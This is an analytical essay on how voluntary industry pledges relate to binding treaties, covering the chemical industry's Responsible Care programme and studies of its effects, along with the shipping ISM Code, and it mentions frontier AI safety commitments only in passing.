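# When company pledges become templates for agreements between states

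## What company pledges, political declarations and treaties each bind

Companies often promise good conduct before any law requires it. A firm may pledge to report its accidents, turn away certain customers or test a product before selling it, and its competitors may then make the same pledge. Governments that want the conduct to spread, or to continue after a change of management, sometimes consider writing it into an agreement between states. Four industries have moved some way from pledges toward such agreements: chemical makers, with their Responsible Care programme (1985); banks, with the Equator Principles (2003); technology companies, with proposals on cybersecurity (from 2014); and developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), with safety commitments that began in 2023.

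Whether a promise made by firms can become a duty between states, and what changes in the process, depends largely on whom each text binds. A pledge covers what a firm will do, whereas a treaty sets out what states owe each other, and firms are not parties to it.

### From a pledge to a treaty

A company pledge is a public promise by one firm about its own conduct. The firm can change or withdraw it at will. A breach has no consequences under international law but sometimes has them under national law. A customer may be able to sue if the firm copied the promise into a contract, and a consumer regulator may treat a false public claim as misleading advertising. Otherwise the firm risks its reputation and perhaps some business.

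A voluntary code is a set of promises that many firms share, usually under a trade association. It binds firms only while they are members. The association can ask for reports, publish poor results or expel a firm, so people who know the subject can at least judge a breach. Some firms adopt codes partly to make a binding law less likely, a motive that researchers call forestalling.

A political declaration is a statement that governments sign without creating a legal duty. The usual example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, whose signatories specified that it could not be registered as a treaty with the United Nations. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) explains that when one government ignores a declaration, the others can protest, appeal to shared principles and apply political pressure, but they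 cannot bring a legal claim or use legal remedies.

A document's title is not enough to tell a declaration from a treaty. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, is drafting guidance on the distinction, and the chair of its drafting committee reported on the work in June 2026 in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026). The committee defined these as written agreements between states or international organisations that do not "as such" create rights or obligations under international law. A clause stating that the text is not binding is "normally sufficient" to show what the signatories intended. Some members wanted to go further and presume that a text with such a clause is not binding. Others objected that governments could then insert the clause into a document whose other provisions pointed to a treaty. The committee also excluded private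 entities from its topic, so its draft does not cover declarations that companies sign alongside governments.

An OECD Recommendation is a text that the Council of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, adopts for its members. According to the OECD, a Recommendation is not legally binding, but it is a political commitment, and governments that adhere to it are expected to do their best to carry it out. Members also expect one another to report on progress, so a government that does nothing has to explain itself to the other members, but not to a court. The Council can also adopt Decisions, which legally bind every member that did not abstain.

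A treaty creates an interstate obligation, a duty that one state owes to others under international law. Article 26 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which governs other treaties, requires the parties to perform what they have agreed in good faith. Under Article 27, a state may not use its national law as an excuse for failing to perform. According to Abbott and colleagues, a state that breaches a treaty legally owes reparation, preferably by restoring what it damaged, otherwise by payment, or by an apology where the injury is not material. Because reparation is often hard to get, an injured state may also respond in proportion, for instance by withdrawing trade concessions of similar value.

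Abbott and colleagues left open whether legal form changes behaviour. Their evidence that it does was indirect. Governments take great care over whether a text is binding, which suggests they believe the difference is real.

### How a treaty reaches a firm

Firms are not parties to treaties, so a treaty normally governs their conduct in two steps. States first promise one another to make private actors under their authority behave in a certain way, an obligation known as the duty to ensure. Each state then imposes that behaviour through its own law.

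The fullest account of how treaty rules apply to companies comes from a dispute chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), which interpreted the rules on mining the deep seabed beyond any country's waters. A private company can mine there only if a state sponsors it, and the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the sponsor a "responsibility to ensure" that the company follows the rules. ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011) explains that treaty rules bind only those who have accepted them under international law, and that they take effect for a mining company through the sponsor's domestic law.

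The chamber held that a sponsor must "exercise best possible efforts" to make the company comply. It must pass laws and take administrative measures that are reasonably suited to securing compliance, and it must watch over their enforcement. If it has done so, it does not have to pay for damage that the company causes anyway. The judges thought it unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation by a company under its jurisdiction, but equally unsatisfactory to let the sponsor off altogether on the general principle that private conduct is not the state's conduct. How much effort is enough varies with the danger and the state of knowledge. Extracting minerals calls for more diligence than exploring for them, and measures that are enough today may fall short once scientists learn more.

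Lawyers distinguish duties of conduct, which require reasonable efforts, from duties of result. The International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, explained the difference in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. A state breaches a duty of result if the result does not come about, but it breaches a duty of conduct only if it fails to use all the means at its disposal. The court found both kinds in the same article of the 1992 climate convention. Publishing a national inventory of greenhouse gas emissions is a duty of result, while cooperating to develop cleaner technology is a duty of conduct.

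The court declined to treat the duty of result as the stricter kind, observing that neither kind is automatically more onerous and that some duties have features of both. It held that a state cannot meet a duty to adopt a policy by adopting one as a formality, and that the policy must be capable of reaching its goal. It also addressed the objection that governments do not themselves emit most greenhouse gases. A government is responsible for its own failure to regulate, so nobody needs to show that a private company's emissions were an act of the state.

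Without a treaty, states have less guidance. A general principle of due diligence holds that a state should not knowingly let others use its territory to harm other states. According to *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), the principle applies only if the state has power over the source of the risk and knows of or anticipates the risk. UNIDIR also reports that lawyers still disagree about whether due diligence is a principle, a free-standing obligation or merely a standard for judging other duties. The International Law Commission took up the topic in 2025. A treaty article that names the activity and the measures avoids most of that disagreement.

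### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott and colleagues proposed measuring how hard or soft a rule is on three sliding scales, only one of which is binding force.

Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds those it addresses. It is strongest when a treaty imposes an unconditional duty and weakest when a text expressly disclaims legal effect. Many treaty clauses fall in between because the drafters asked states only to "endeavor" to do something, or to do it in light of their national circumstances.

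Precision is the degree to which a rule specifies what it requires. A vague rule can be stricter than an exact one. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who usually travel at 50 miles an hour, who may slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55. But between states, the government that a vague rule was meant to restrain is usually the one interpreting it.

Delegation is the degree to which the parties have given authority to a third party, such as a court that settles disputes or an agency that writes detailed rules and monitors compliance. *The Concept of International Delegation* points out that a highly precise agreement may involve little delegation, presumably because an exact text leaves the third party little to decide.

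Obligation, precision and delegation can vary independently. The Vienna Convention of 1985, on the ozone layer, was binding but mostly general, and it gave no authority to an independent body. Two years later the Montreal Protocol added exact rules but still delegated little. The Helsinki Final Act was fairly exact but not legally binding. None of the three measures captures how much a rule requires. Abbott and colleagues deliberately kept substance separate, because a declaration and a treaty can contain the same words, and a treaty that is binding, precise and backed by an independent authority can still require very little.

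### One clause, rewritten

Suppose a chemical maker pledges, "We will not sell this solvent to buyers without safe storage." That is clear enough for the firm, because its sales managers know the product and most of the customers, and the firm can quietly tighten its practice if they misjudge a case. Governments then put the sentence in a treaty nearly unchanged, so that each state "shall ensure" that nobody under its jurisdiction sells the solvent to buyers without safe storage. The legal obligation has gone from none to near the top of the scale, but the wording is no more precise and nobody new is checking compliance.

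The drafters first have to define the solvent by its chemical name and a threshold concentration, above which a mixture counts as the solvent and the duty applies. They also have to describe safe storage in terms that a stranger could check, such as closed steel drums in a ventilated room, over a tray large enough to hold a spill from the biggest drum.

Treaty drafters can take a shortcut by citing the industry's own storage manual instead of restating it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. States have done this before. The regulations on seabed exploration require states to apply the precautionary approach as it appears in the Rio Declaration of 1992, and ITLOS held that this turned a non-binding statement into a binding obligation. With a manual, the drafters must also choose an edition. If the treaty refers to the current edition, the trade association can change states' duties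 by revising the manual. If it refers to a fixed edition, those duties stay the same even as industry practice changes.

Next, each state must name a national authority to decide whether a given warehouse meets the definition, a decision the firm used to make for itself. The authority must tell sellers what it has decided, which it can do with a licence. The buyer applies, the authority examines the storage, and the seller asks to see the licence before shipping. Licensing also shifts part of the burden to buyers, who had promised nothing in the original pledge.

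A licence issued in March proves little about the state of the drums in November. So the treaty needs an inspector with a right to enter the site and see the sales records. This is verification, or checking by someone other than the promiser. The inspector also needs a penalty to invoke, and since the treaty cannot fine a company directly, each state has to write one into its own law.

Last comes a rule for leaving. The firm could delete its sentence overnight. Treaties commonly ask for notice, and Abbott and colleagues cite a formula from arms control that lets a state withdraw only if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Since the state itself makes that decision, the formula restrains it less than the solemn wording suggests. After all this, the article might read:

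> 1. Each Party shall ensure that no person under its jurisdiction sells the solvent to a buyer who does not hold a storage licence.
> 2. Within one year, each Party shall name an authority to issue licences under the standards in Annex A and to inspect every licensed site at least once every two years.
> 3. Each Party shall impose penalties that exceed the profit from an unlawful sale.
> 4. A Party may withdraw on twelve months' written notice.

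The company that made the original pledge no longer appears in the text. Paragraph 1 imposes a duty of conduct, so a state that inspects and prosecutes as it should has complied even if a trader forges a licence. Naming the authority within a year is a duty of result. A state that misses the deadline is in breach even if nothing has leaked, because state responsibility does not depend on damage. On the three measures, the article scores high for obligation and precision but still low for delegation, because the inspectors work for the governments that made the promise and no outside body reviews whether a state's inspections are serious.

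The treaty also has a narrower reach than the pledge, which covered every sale the firm made, in any country. The treaty covers only sales by people under its parties' jurisdiction, so a buyer with a leaking shed can order from a maker elsewhere. For a while, a short pledge from the three largest producers could keep more solvent out of unsafe warehouses than a carefully drafted treaty that their home countries have not joined.

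### Six questions for each case

The same six questions show what happened to the original promise in each of the four industries.

1. **Whom does the text bind?** The answer may be one firm, the members of an association, or states that must then legislate for firms.
2. **How exact is the promise?** Words such as "safe" or "appropriate" leave the judgement to whoever applies them.
3. **Who checks?** The promiser may report on itself, pay an auditor, or face an inspector whom it did not choose.
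4. **What follows a breach?** Embarrassment, expulsion from an association, a fine under national law and a claim by another state are very different prospects.
5. **How can a signatory leave the text or rewrite it?** It matters who holds the pen for later changes, as the storage manual shows.
6. **Which important actors are missing?** For the solvent, that would be the producer whose government never signed.

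## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, 1985 to 2023

Responsible Care is a voluntary code under which chemical companies promise to run their plants, move their products and dispose of their waste safely. Canadian companies started it in 1985, and it has since spread to nearly 70 economies. Economists have tested its effect on pollution and accidents, with conflicting results. Governments mentioned the programme with approval in United Nations texts of 1992 and 2006 but never adopted its contents as obligations of their own.

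### From one page to 152 promises

In the early 1980s Dow Canada surveyed people living at different distances from its plants. People within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself, while those further away judged it by what they thought of the chemical industry as a whole. A company gained little from being careful while the public blamed it for other companies' accidents. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) traces the programme to the survey's finding.

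The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979, which nobody had to sign. A dozen companies signed in 1983. When the association asked the rest to follow, several balked, partly because their lawyers feared that after an accident a judge would treat the statement as the standard of proper care. In December 1984, gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The association then required companies to commit to the statement as a condition of membership. Moffet and colleagues date that decision to 1984, while the industry counts 1985 as the programme's first year.

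The companies also hoped to forestall regulation. The federal government was reviewing its law on environmental contaminants, and Canadian executives had watched rules multiply in the United States. They knew that a short statement of good intentions would not persuade anyone, so the association set up six task forces to write detailed codes. A panel of 12 unpaid outsiders, including environmental and labour advocates, sent each draft back six or seven times on average. The six final codes contained 152 elements and covered research, manufacturing, transport, distribution, hazardous waste, and relations with people living near plants.

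Other national associations took up the idea quickly. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, made the programme compulsory for its members in 1989, during a decade in which the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The British association adopted it the same year and, according to Process Engineering's *Responsible Care racks up ten years of action* (2000), later made it compulsory too. By 2000 the programme had reached 45 countries.

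Each association wrote its own version. Moffet and colleagues note that in many countries a company could belong to the association without joining the programme, and that many programmes in developing countries had no audits. Most of what researchers know about the code's effects comes from the United States, where the government collects pollution and accident data from both members and non-members.

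### How the code works

The association influences companies through membership, because a firm that wants its information, contacts and lobbying has to accept the code. In Canada, the chief executive signs the code, and the company then has three years to put all 152 elements into practice. The original American version had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices.

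Most of these practices concern how a company organises itself. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the American codes set standards for inputs but not for outputs. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company decide how much to reduce, so a company could comply by phasing out a solvent or by using less office paper. The distribution code required measures appropriate to the level of risk, and Nash observes in *Industry Codes of Practice* that companies judged for themselves what was appropriate.

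At first the companies also checked themselves. Each American member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result and sent it to the association. There was no deadline, and only the consultant hired to add up the results knew how any single company was doing. In 1996 the association's board set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving the names of slow members to one of its committees. In 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the code and circulate the ranking among them.

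The association had still not expelled anyone for failing to meet the code. One board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust rules limit the penalties that competitors may agree to impose on one another. That left embarrassment as the means of enforcement. In Canada, chief executives met every quarter in regional groups to compare progress, and the association's staff thought most of them complied because they did not want to admit failure in front of their peers.

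Outsiders began taking part in the checks in 1994, when the Canadian association started sending each member a team that included industry experts, an advisory panel member and a local resident. It later required a repeat visit every three years. The American association also offered its members an optional review in 1994. Its reviewers checked, for instance, whether a company had a documented plan for responding to transport accidents, but not whether the plan would work.

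Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) report in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that in 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an American advocacy organisation, telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about their safety and environmental policies, which the programme obliged them to make public. About 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered all nine questions. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

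In 2002 the American association approved a rule requiring members to be certified by independent auditors. The rule took effect in 2005. Members had until the end of 2007 to finish the first round and must renew their certificates every three years. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) counts nearly 1,200 facilities that undergo these audits.

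### Pollution and accidents

Industry associations usually report how much their members have improved. Canadian members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63% between 1992 and 1999 while output grew. Moffet and colleagues warn against crediting Responsible Care with the whole reduction, because compulsory reporting, government programmes and legal limits also pushed companies to cut emissions. To find out what the programme added, researchers need to compare members with companies that never joined.

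King and Lenox made that comparison for the United States. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register in which factories must report their releases of listed chemicals, for 1987 to 1996. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms, of which 130 took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Since a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, they weighted each release by toxicity:

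> weighted emissions of a plant = sum over all chemicals of (pounds released ÷ reportable quantity)

The reportable quantity is the size of accidental spill that triggers emergency action under American law. It is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. King and Lenox then estimated what a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit that year. They scored each plant by the gap between its actual and expected emissions.

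Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and afterwards their environmental scores improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap in improvement was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. This estimate depended on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them, so the test had little statistical power. King and Lenox concluded that they had no evidence of a benefit, but they did not insist that the programme had done harm.

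The study also found that emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, but members did not. The study suggests that the programme may have turned public attention toward the companies outside it, or that members may have reported their emissions more carefully at the start and so looked dirtier than they were.

Comparing members' pollution with non-members' is difficult because firms choose whether to join. A company with a pollution problem that is hard to fix may join for advice or to protect its reputation, and would have improved slowly whether or not it joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this effect in a study of 3,278 American plants between 1988 and 2001. They needed a factor that made a firm more likely to join but did not itself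 change pollution at the plant they were measuring, and they based it partly on the firm's other plants.

*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, illustrates the idea with Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership becomes cheaper or more useful for the company as a whole. When Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member plant too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. The method assumes that cleaner technology does not spread from one plant to the other. If it did spread, the method would make membership look better than it is, so a finding that members pollute more would be harder to dismiss.

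The published study found that plants whose owners had joined the programme raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with statistically equivalent plants whose owners had not, while pollution from all plants was falling by about 4% a year. The size of the increase is uncertain because the earlier draft, with 2,735 plants, found no significant average effect, and its main estimate ranged from a 2% reduction to a 12% rise. Neither version found that the programme meaningfully reduced pollution.

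The same two economists reached the opposite result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. They counted only accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

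*Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, contains the figures behind this estimate. The raw accident rate was higher at member plants, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12 elsewhere. The benefit appears only after a correction for the kind of firm that joins. According to their model, member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 without the programme, almost four times the rate recorded at non-member plants. Chemical plants do differ that much in danger, but the estimate relies heavily on the statistical correction, and the result was significant only at the 10% level. When they instead matched member plants with similar non-member plants, the estimated benefit shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. They calculate that even this smaller reduction would save about $180 million a year.

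Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast between accidents and pollution to what each costs a company. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, and managers can achieve much of the reduction by paying attention to safety. The programme made them pay attention, because chief executives had to sign the annual reports and face their peers. Cutting pollution often takes new equipment, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals on the federal register, so a company that released less of them might gain nothing. On this account, the code worked where companies already had a reason to do what it required.

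The absence of sanctions may also matter. King and Lenox contrast the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another. A government regulator with the power to close plants backed the Institute. The Institute twice passed its findings to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. No chemical company faced anything comparable for breaking the code.

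The American association responded with certification. When King and Lenox's work attracted attention in 2002, an association official told the Duke Chronicle, a university newspaper, that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme had outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). The association's 2005 certification rule applied only to members, so later researchers could test whether outside checks made the difference.

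Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no discernible effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period. The code's contents help explain these results. An auditor can confirm that a company has a working management system, but cannot enforce an emissions limit where the code sets none.

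In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues applied a similar model to the years 1995 to 2010 and found that membership no longer reduced accidents significantly, which is a reason for caution about the earlier, more favourable result. Either the benefit was limited to the early years, when memories of Bhopal were fresh, or the rest of the industry had caught up.

The chemical companies did benefit. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm did more harm to other firms after a major crisis in the industry, and less once the companies had formed their programme. Dow Canada had wanted this kind of protection from the start.

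### Inspectors and judges

Some national authorities gave the code practical weight without making it law. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?*, found that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration made fewer planned inspections of member plants than of other plants, and that these inspections may have been more lenient. Planned inspections are informative here because a plant's recent conduct does not trigger them. The overall chance of an inspection did not fall, since inspectors still came after accidents and complaints. Members received less routine scrutiny in the same decades that their pollution record was no better than that of other plants.

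Canadian courts could use the code to judge companies. Under most Canadian environmental laws, once the prosecution proves that a company caused the harm, the company must show that it took proper care. Judges decide what proper care means partly by looking at normal practice in the industry, so the lawyers who worried in 1983 had reason to. Moffet and colleagues report that many people expected judges to hold chemical companies to something like the code. In the one clear case, however, the court approved a different standard. The 1996 settlement in Alberta required Prospec Chemicals to obtain certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, even though the company had applied to join the Canadian association.

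### Rio, Dubai and Bonn

In Agenda 21, the non-binding action plan adopted at the Rio summit in 1992, governments encouraged companies to adopt codes of conduct and report on them. The chapter on business and industry gives Responsible Care as an example, alongside a charter from the International Chamber of Commerce. Governments recommended the code to companies but accepted none of it themselves. The International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), the worldwide federation of the national associations, overstates this in a timeline in its *Responsible Care*, where it writes that the summit "adopted" the programme as a model for voluntary initiatives.

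Ten years later, at a summit in Johannesburg, governments set a goal that by 2020 the world would produce and use chemicals in ways that minimised significant harm to health and the environment. Responsible Care received an award at the same summit. In its reply to King and Lenox, the American association cited the summit's formal recognition of the programme, presumably meaning this award. According to Dumitrescu, in *The Chemical Industry and Sustainable Development*, the award came from the International Chamber of Commerce, a business body, and the UN Environment Programme.

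The next step was the Strategic Approach to International Chemicals Management (SAICM), which a conference of governments, companies and civil society groups adopted in Dubai in February 2006. It comprises a declaration, a policy strategy and a plan of action, and is expressly not legally binding. Dumitrescu, who worked for the European industry's trade association, describes the plan as guidance to help governments set priorities. The declaration credits the private sector with considerable efforts and names Responsible Care.

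ICCA launched its Responsible Care Global Charter at a side event during the conference, along with a separate strategy on product safety. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, wrote to congratulate its leaders on "inspiring models of voluntary self-regulation for other industries to consider following". States did not negotiate the charter, sign it or append it to SAICM.

The Responsible Care charter would not have given governments much to copy. The Canadian codes had 152 elements, and outsiders could check at least some of them. ICCA's current summary of the charter lists six commitments, including to "contribute to sustainability" and to promote a corporate culture that supports safe chemicals management. The charter had to suit associations from Uruguay to Japan, so it had lost most of the detail before governments looked at it. SAICM's goal of minimising significant harm was no more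 exact. The two texts share aims such as better information about chemicals, but neither limits how much a company may pollute.

Governments made more use of the industry's safety data than of its code. In a programme that ICCA launched in 1998, companies that made the same high-volume chemical pooled their data and submitted joint assessments to the OECD, where government experts and non-governmental organisations reviewed them. The government experts could reject an assessment, a power they never had over Responsible Care. By November 2006 the OECD had accepted assessments of 465 substances.

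The world missed the 2020 goal. In Bonn in September 2023, governments, companies and civil society groups adopted a successor to SAICM, the Global Framework on Chemicals. It has 28 targets and, like SAICM, is voluntary, but its drafters addressed companies more directly. One target is for companies to carry out measures by 2030 that prevent harm from chemicals throughout their life cycle, or minimise it where prevention is not feasible. Another is for governments to have laws in force by 2030 that do the same, as appropriate to their national circumstances.

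Together, these two targets resemble the two steps by which a treaty comes to apply to a firm, but neither is binding, and the clause on national circumstances lets each government judge its own effort. The company target is also about as vague as the industry's charter. Governments wrote binding duties for chemical plants in other settings, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, but they did not make the contents of this code binding.

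### The argument from weak regulators

The industry's case for a voluntary programme is strongest in countries whose governments cannot inspect chemical plants properly. A multinational company knows the hazards of its products better than a small ministry does, and it can train local managers long before parliament passes a law. Canada's experience offers some support. Large companies there helped smaller ones install emission controls, despite some unease about helping competitors, and Moffet and colleagues think this achieved more than the firms could have achieved separately.

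ICCA concentrates its training on China, India and Africa. By its own count, it has contributed about €860,000 to 79 projects since 2019, mostly workshops and similar events. A Kenyan programme, hosted by the national manufacturers' association, started in 2021. ICCA says the training is also meant to help countries build capacity for regulation, not only for voluntary schemes. It also has a seat on the board of the UN fund that supported projects under SAICM.

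The sums are small for an industry of this size, at roughly €11,000 a project. Critics' more basic objection is that the programme depends on the institutions it is supposed to stand in for. In Canada and the United States, companies joined under threat of regulation. Researchers could test the results only because American law made factories report their emissions, and King and Lenox remark that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. In countries with weak regulators, the threat is weaker, the data are missing, and the programme often had no audits.

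Critics also fear that the programme weakens regulators. Canadian environmental and labour groups complained that the association used Responsible Care to argue against giving the federal government stronger powers over toxic substances. In 1993 an official of the US Environmental Protection Agency observed that the American association was attacking regulations while running the programme. The Canadian association said that voluntary programmes "need to be backed up by a government willing to actually regulate". The two sides agree on that principle, and a training budget for poor countries would do most good if it came with money for inspectors.

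### Answers to the six questions

1. The code binds companies that belong to a national association which has made it compulsory. SAICM and the Global Framework legally bind no one, whether state or company.

2. The Canadian and American codes are fairly exact about procedures, such as having an emergency plan, and vague about results. Since 1998 American members have had to set at least one performance goal, but each company picks its own. The texts that governments adopted are vaguer than the national codes, apart from their target dates.

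3. Members at first reported on themselves. Since 1994 Canadian members have faced a visiting team that includes a neighbour of the plant, and since 2005 American members have needed an outside auditor's certificate. No international body inspects anyone under the programme or under the UN texts.

4. A breach usually leads to pressure from other chief executives. The Canadian association once asked a company to leave because it would not meet the requirements on public outreach. When another member, Tioxide, received the largest penalty ever imposed under federal environmental law in 1995, the punishment came from a court. The Canadian association treats such violations as a "red flag" and decides case by case. In the United States some firms reportedly resigned under pressure, but the association's position is that it has expelled nobody.

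5. A company can leave by resigning from its association, though it may then have to explain the decision to a judge after an accident. The associations also control the text. The American one replaced its original codes with a new management system in 2003, and it needed no government's consent.

6. Small companies are the main absentees. In Canada the members made more than 90% of the country's chemicals, but hundreds of firms that blend those chemicals into other products stayed outside. In the United States members owned about a third of the facilities that King and Lenox studied. The list of ICCA's member associations in 2007, a year after the Dubai conference, included none from China, India or Russia.

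## Two treaties that reached private companies, in shipping and chemicals, 1981 to 1998

Responsible Care stayed voluntary, but in the same years governments wrote binding rules on how private companies run ships and on what chemical plants may make. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in April 1997, and the International Safety Management Code (ISM Code) became compulsory for the first ships in July 1998. Shipowners contributed a code of their own, while chemical makers mostly contributed access to their plants and advice on how to inspect them.

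### The shipowners' code and two ferry disasters

The International Chamber of Shipping (ICS), a federation of national shipowners' associations, says its members now cover about 80% of the world's merchant tonnage. Its sister body, the International Shipping Federation, began in 1909 as a strike-breaking organisation. In 1981 the two bodies wrote a Code of Good Management Practice in Safe Ship Operation, and in 1982 they sent it to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping.

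IMO began work on rules for company management only after an accident. On 6 March 1987 the British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge, in Belgium, with its bow doors open and capsized. *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, from the British accident investigators at MAIB, puts the deaths at 193. Lord Justice Sheen, who led the inquiry, called the company's management failures "the disease of sloppiness", a phrase that IMO's *Safety management and safety culture* still quotes. In November 1987 IMO's Assembly asked for guidelines on how companies should manage passenger ferries, on board and from the office.

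Sharma (2025), in *Historical Insights into Designing International Maritime Safety Management Regulation*, traced the drafting through IMO's records. A consultant wrote the first draft in early 1988, after talking to the industry. Sweden, which chaired the working group, suggested that the group also consider the shipowners' code, and a forum of oil companies proposed borrowing the code's format. The shipowners' associations themselves mainly complained that the consultant's draft was too detailed. The Nordic countries then submitted a shorter revision, which the group worked from.

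The guidelines that IMO (1989) adopted were in "a recommendatory form only". They contain praise for the technical guides of several industry bodies, including the International Chamber of Shipping, but do not mention the chamber's management code. Sharma does not trace any clause to it either. The record suggests that the shipowners' code was one of several inputs to the ISM Code, rather than the text that was made binding. The shipowners' lobbying probably counted for more than their wording. They wanted a concise text that left each company free to organise itself, and they got one, though the Nordic governments wanted the same.

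The 1989 IMO guidelines also left out the two measures Britain most wanted. After the *Herald* disaster, Britain had proposed that every company name a person ashore responsible for monitoring the safety of its ships, and that each ship carry an operations manual. It put both into its own law in 1988, but other governments at IMO replied that shipping companies differed too much for a single arrangement.

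In April 1990 a fire on another ferry, the *Scandinavian Star*, killed 159 people. The Norwegian inquiry called for the 1989 principles to become compulsory and for flag states (the states where ships are registered) to check compliance. It also quoted British officials who felt other countries had treated the lessons of the *Herald* as applying only to Britain. Sharma argues that the *Scandinavian Star* did more than the *Herald* to shape the final rules. The timing supports this, since governments soon accepted both British proposals and began drafting a binding text. As a stopgap, revised guidelines (IMO 1991) replaced the 1989 version.

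Privately written rules from outside shipping entered the code through a new draft that the Nordic countries submitted in 1991. The draft adapted provisions from the ISO 9000 series, the quality management standards of the International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies. Many shipping companies were already adopting the standards. The provisions covered internal audits, management reviews and independent verification, so outsiders could check a company's management system.

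### From a code to a treaty

The IMO adopted the ISM Code in November 1993, but it was not binding at first. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Guidance Regarding Voluntary Compliance with the International Management Code* (1994) advised American owners on following it in the meantime.

Governments disagreed about how to make the Code binding. The obvious choice was to add it to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which already set standards for hulls, lifeboats and fire equipment. Japan and Greece objected that SOLAS dealt with ships, not private companies. Greece also doubted that a flag state could check a company whose offices were in another country. This doubt was reasonable, because an owner in one country may register a ship in a second and hire a manager in a third.

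The treaty dealt with this by attaching the company's duty to its ships. AMSA (2011), the Australian regulator's order putting the Code into national law, reproduces the Code's definition of "Company", which is the owner, or any manager or charterer that has taken over responsibility for operating the ship. If the company fails to meet the Code, the ship cannot lawfully sail, wherever the company has its offices.

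In May 1994 a conference added a short chapter to SOLAS that requires companies and ships to comply with the Code. The chapter incorporates the Code by reference, but the Code belongs to IMO, so governments control later changes. The Code is mostly worded as what a company "should" do, and the SOLAS chapter makes those provisions mandatory. The chapter did not go through IMO's usual committee review. Denmark submitted the draft directly to the conference, after a correspondence group had received comments from 11 of its 23 member countries.

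The duty applied from 1 July 1998 to passenger ships, and to tankers, bulk carriers and high-speed cargo craft of at least 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume. It applied to other cargo ships of that size four years later.

The shipowners' associations kept a role in interpreting the Code by writing guidelines to help companies apply it. IMO's advice to national authorities, *Verifying compliance with the ISM code*, refers to these guidelines. Under this advice, a company must take account of industry recommendations when it designs its safety system, and auditors should encourage it to adopt them, but the recommendations are not mandatory.

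### How the ISM Code works

The company first writes a safety management system. According to the contents list of IMO's *International Management Code for the Safe Operation of Ships*, the system must cover areas including the master's authority, crewing, emergencies, accident reports and maintenance. The company must also name a designated person ashore.

The flag state then audits the company and issues a Document of Compliance. If the company holds this document, each of its ships can receive a Safety Management Certificate after a separate audit on board. Most flag states delegate these audits to "recognised organisations", typically the classification societies that also survey ships' hulls and engines. Shipowners choose and pay these societies, which gives them a commercial reason to be lenient.

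Foreign ports provide a second check. An inspector may board any visiting ship, ask for its certificates, look for signs that the crew does not follow the system, and detain the ship if the faults are serious. Regional agreements between port authorities help inspectors decide which ships to target. An inspection shows only the ship's condition at the time and is less thorough than a flag state's audit ought to be. But the port does not depend on the shipowner's fees, and the owner loses income while the ship is detained.

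### Safer ships or thicker binders

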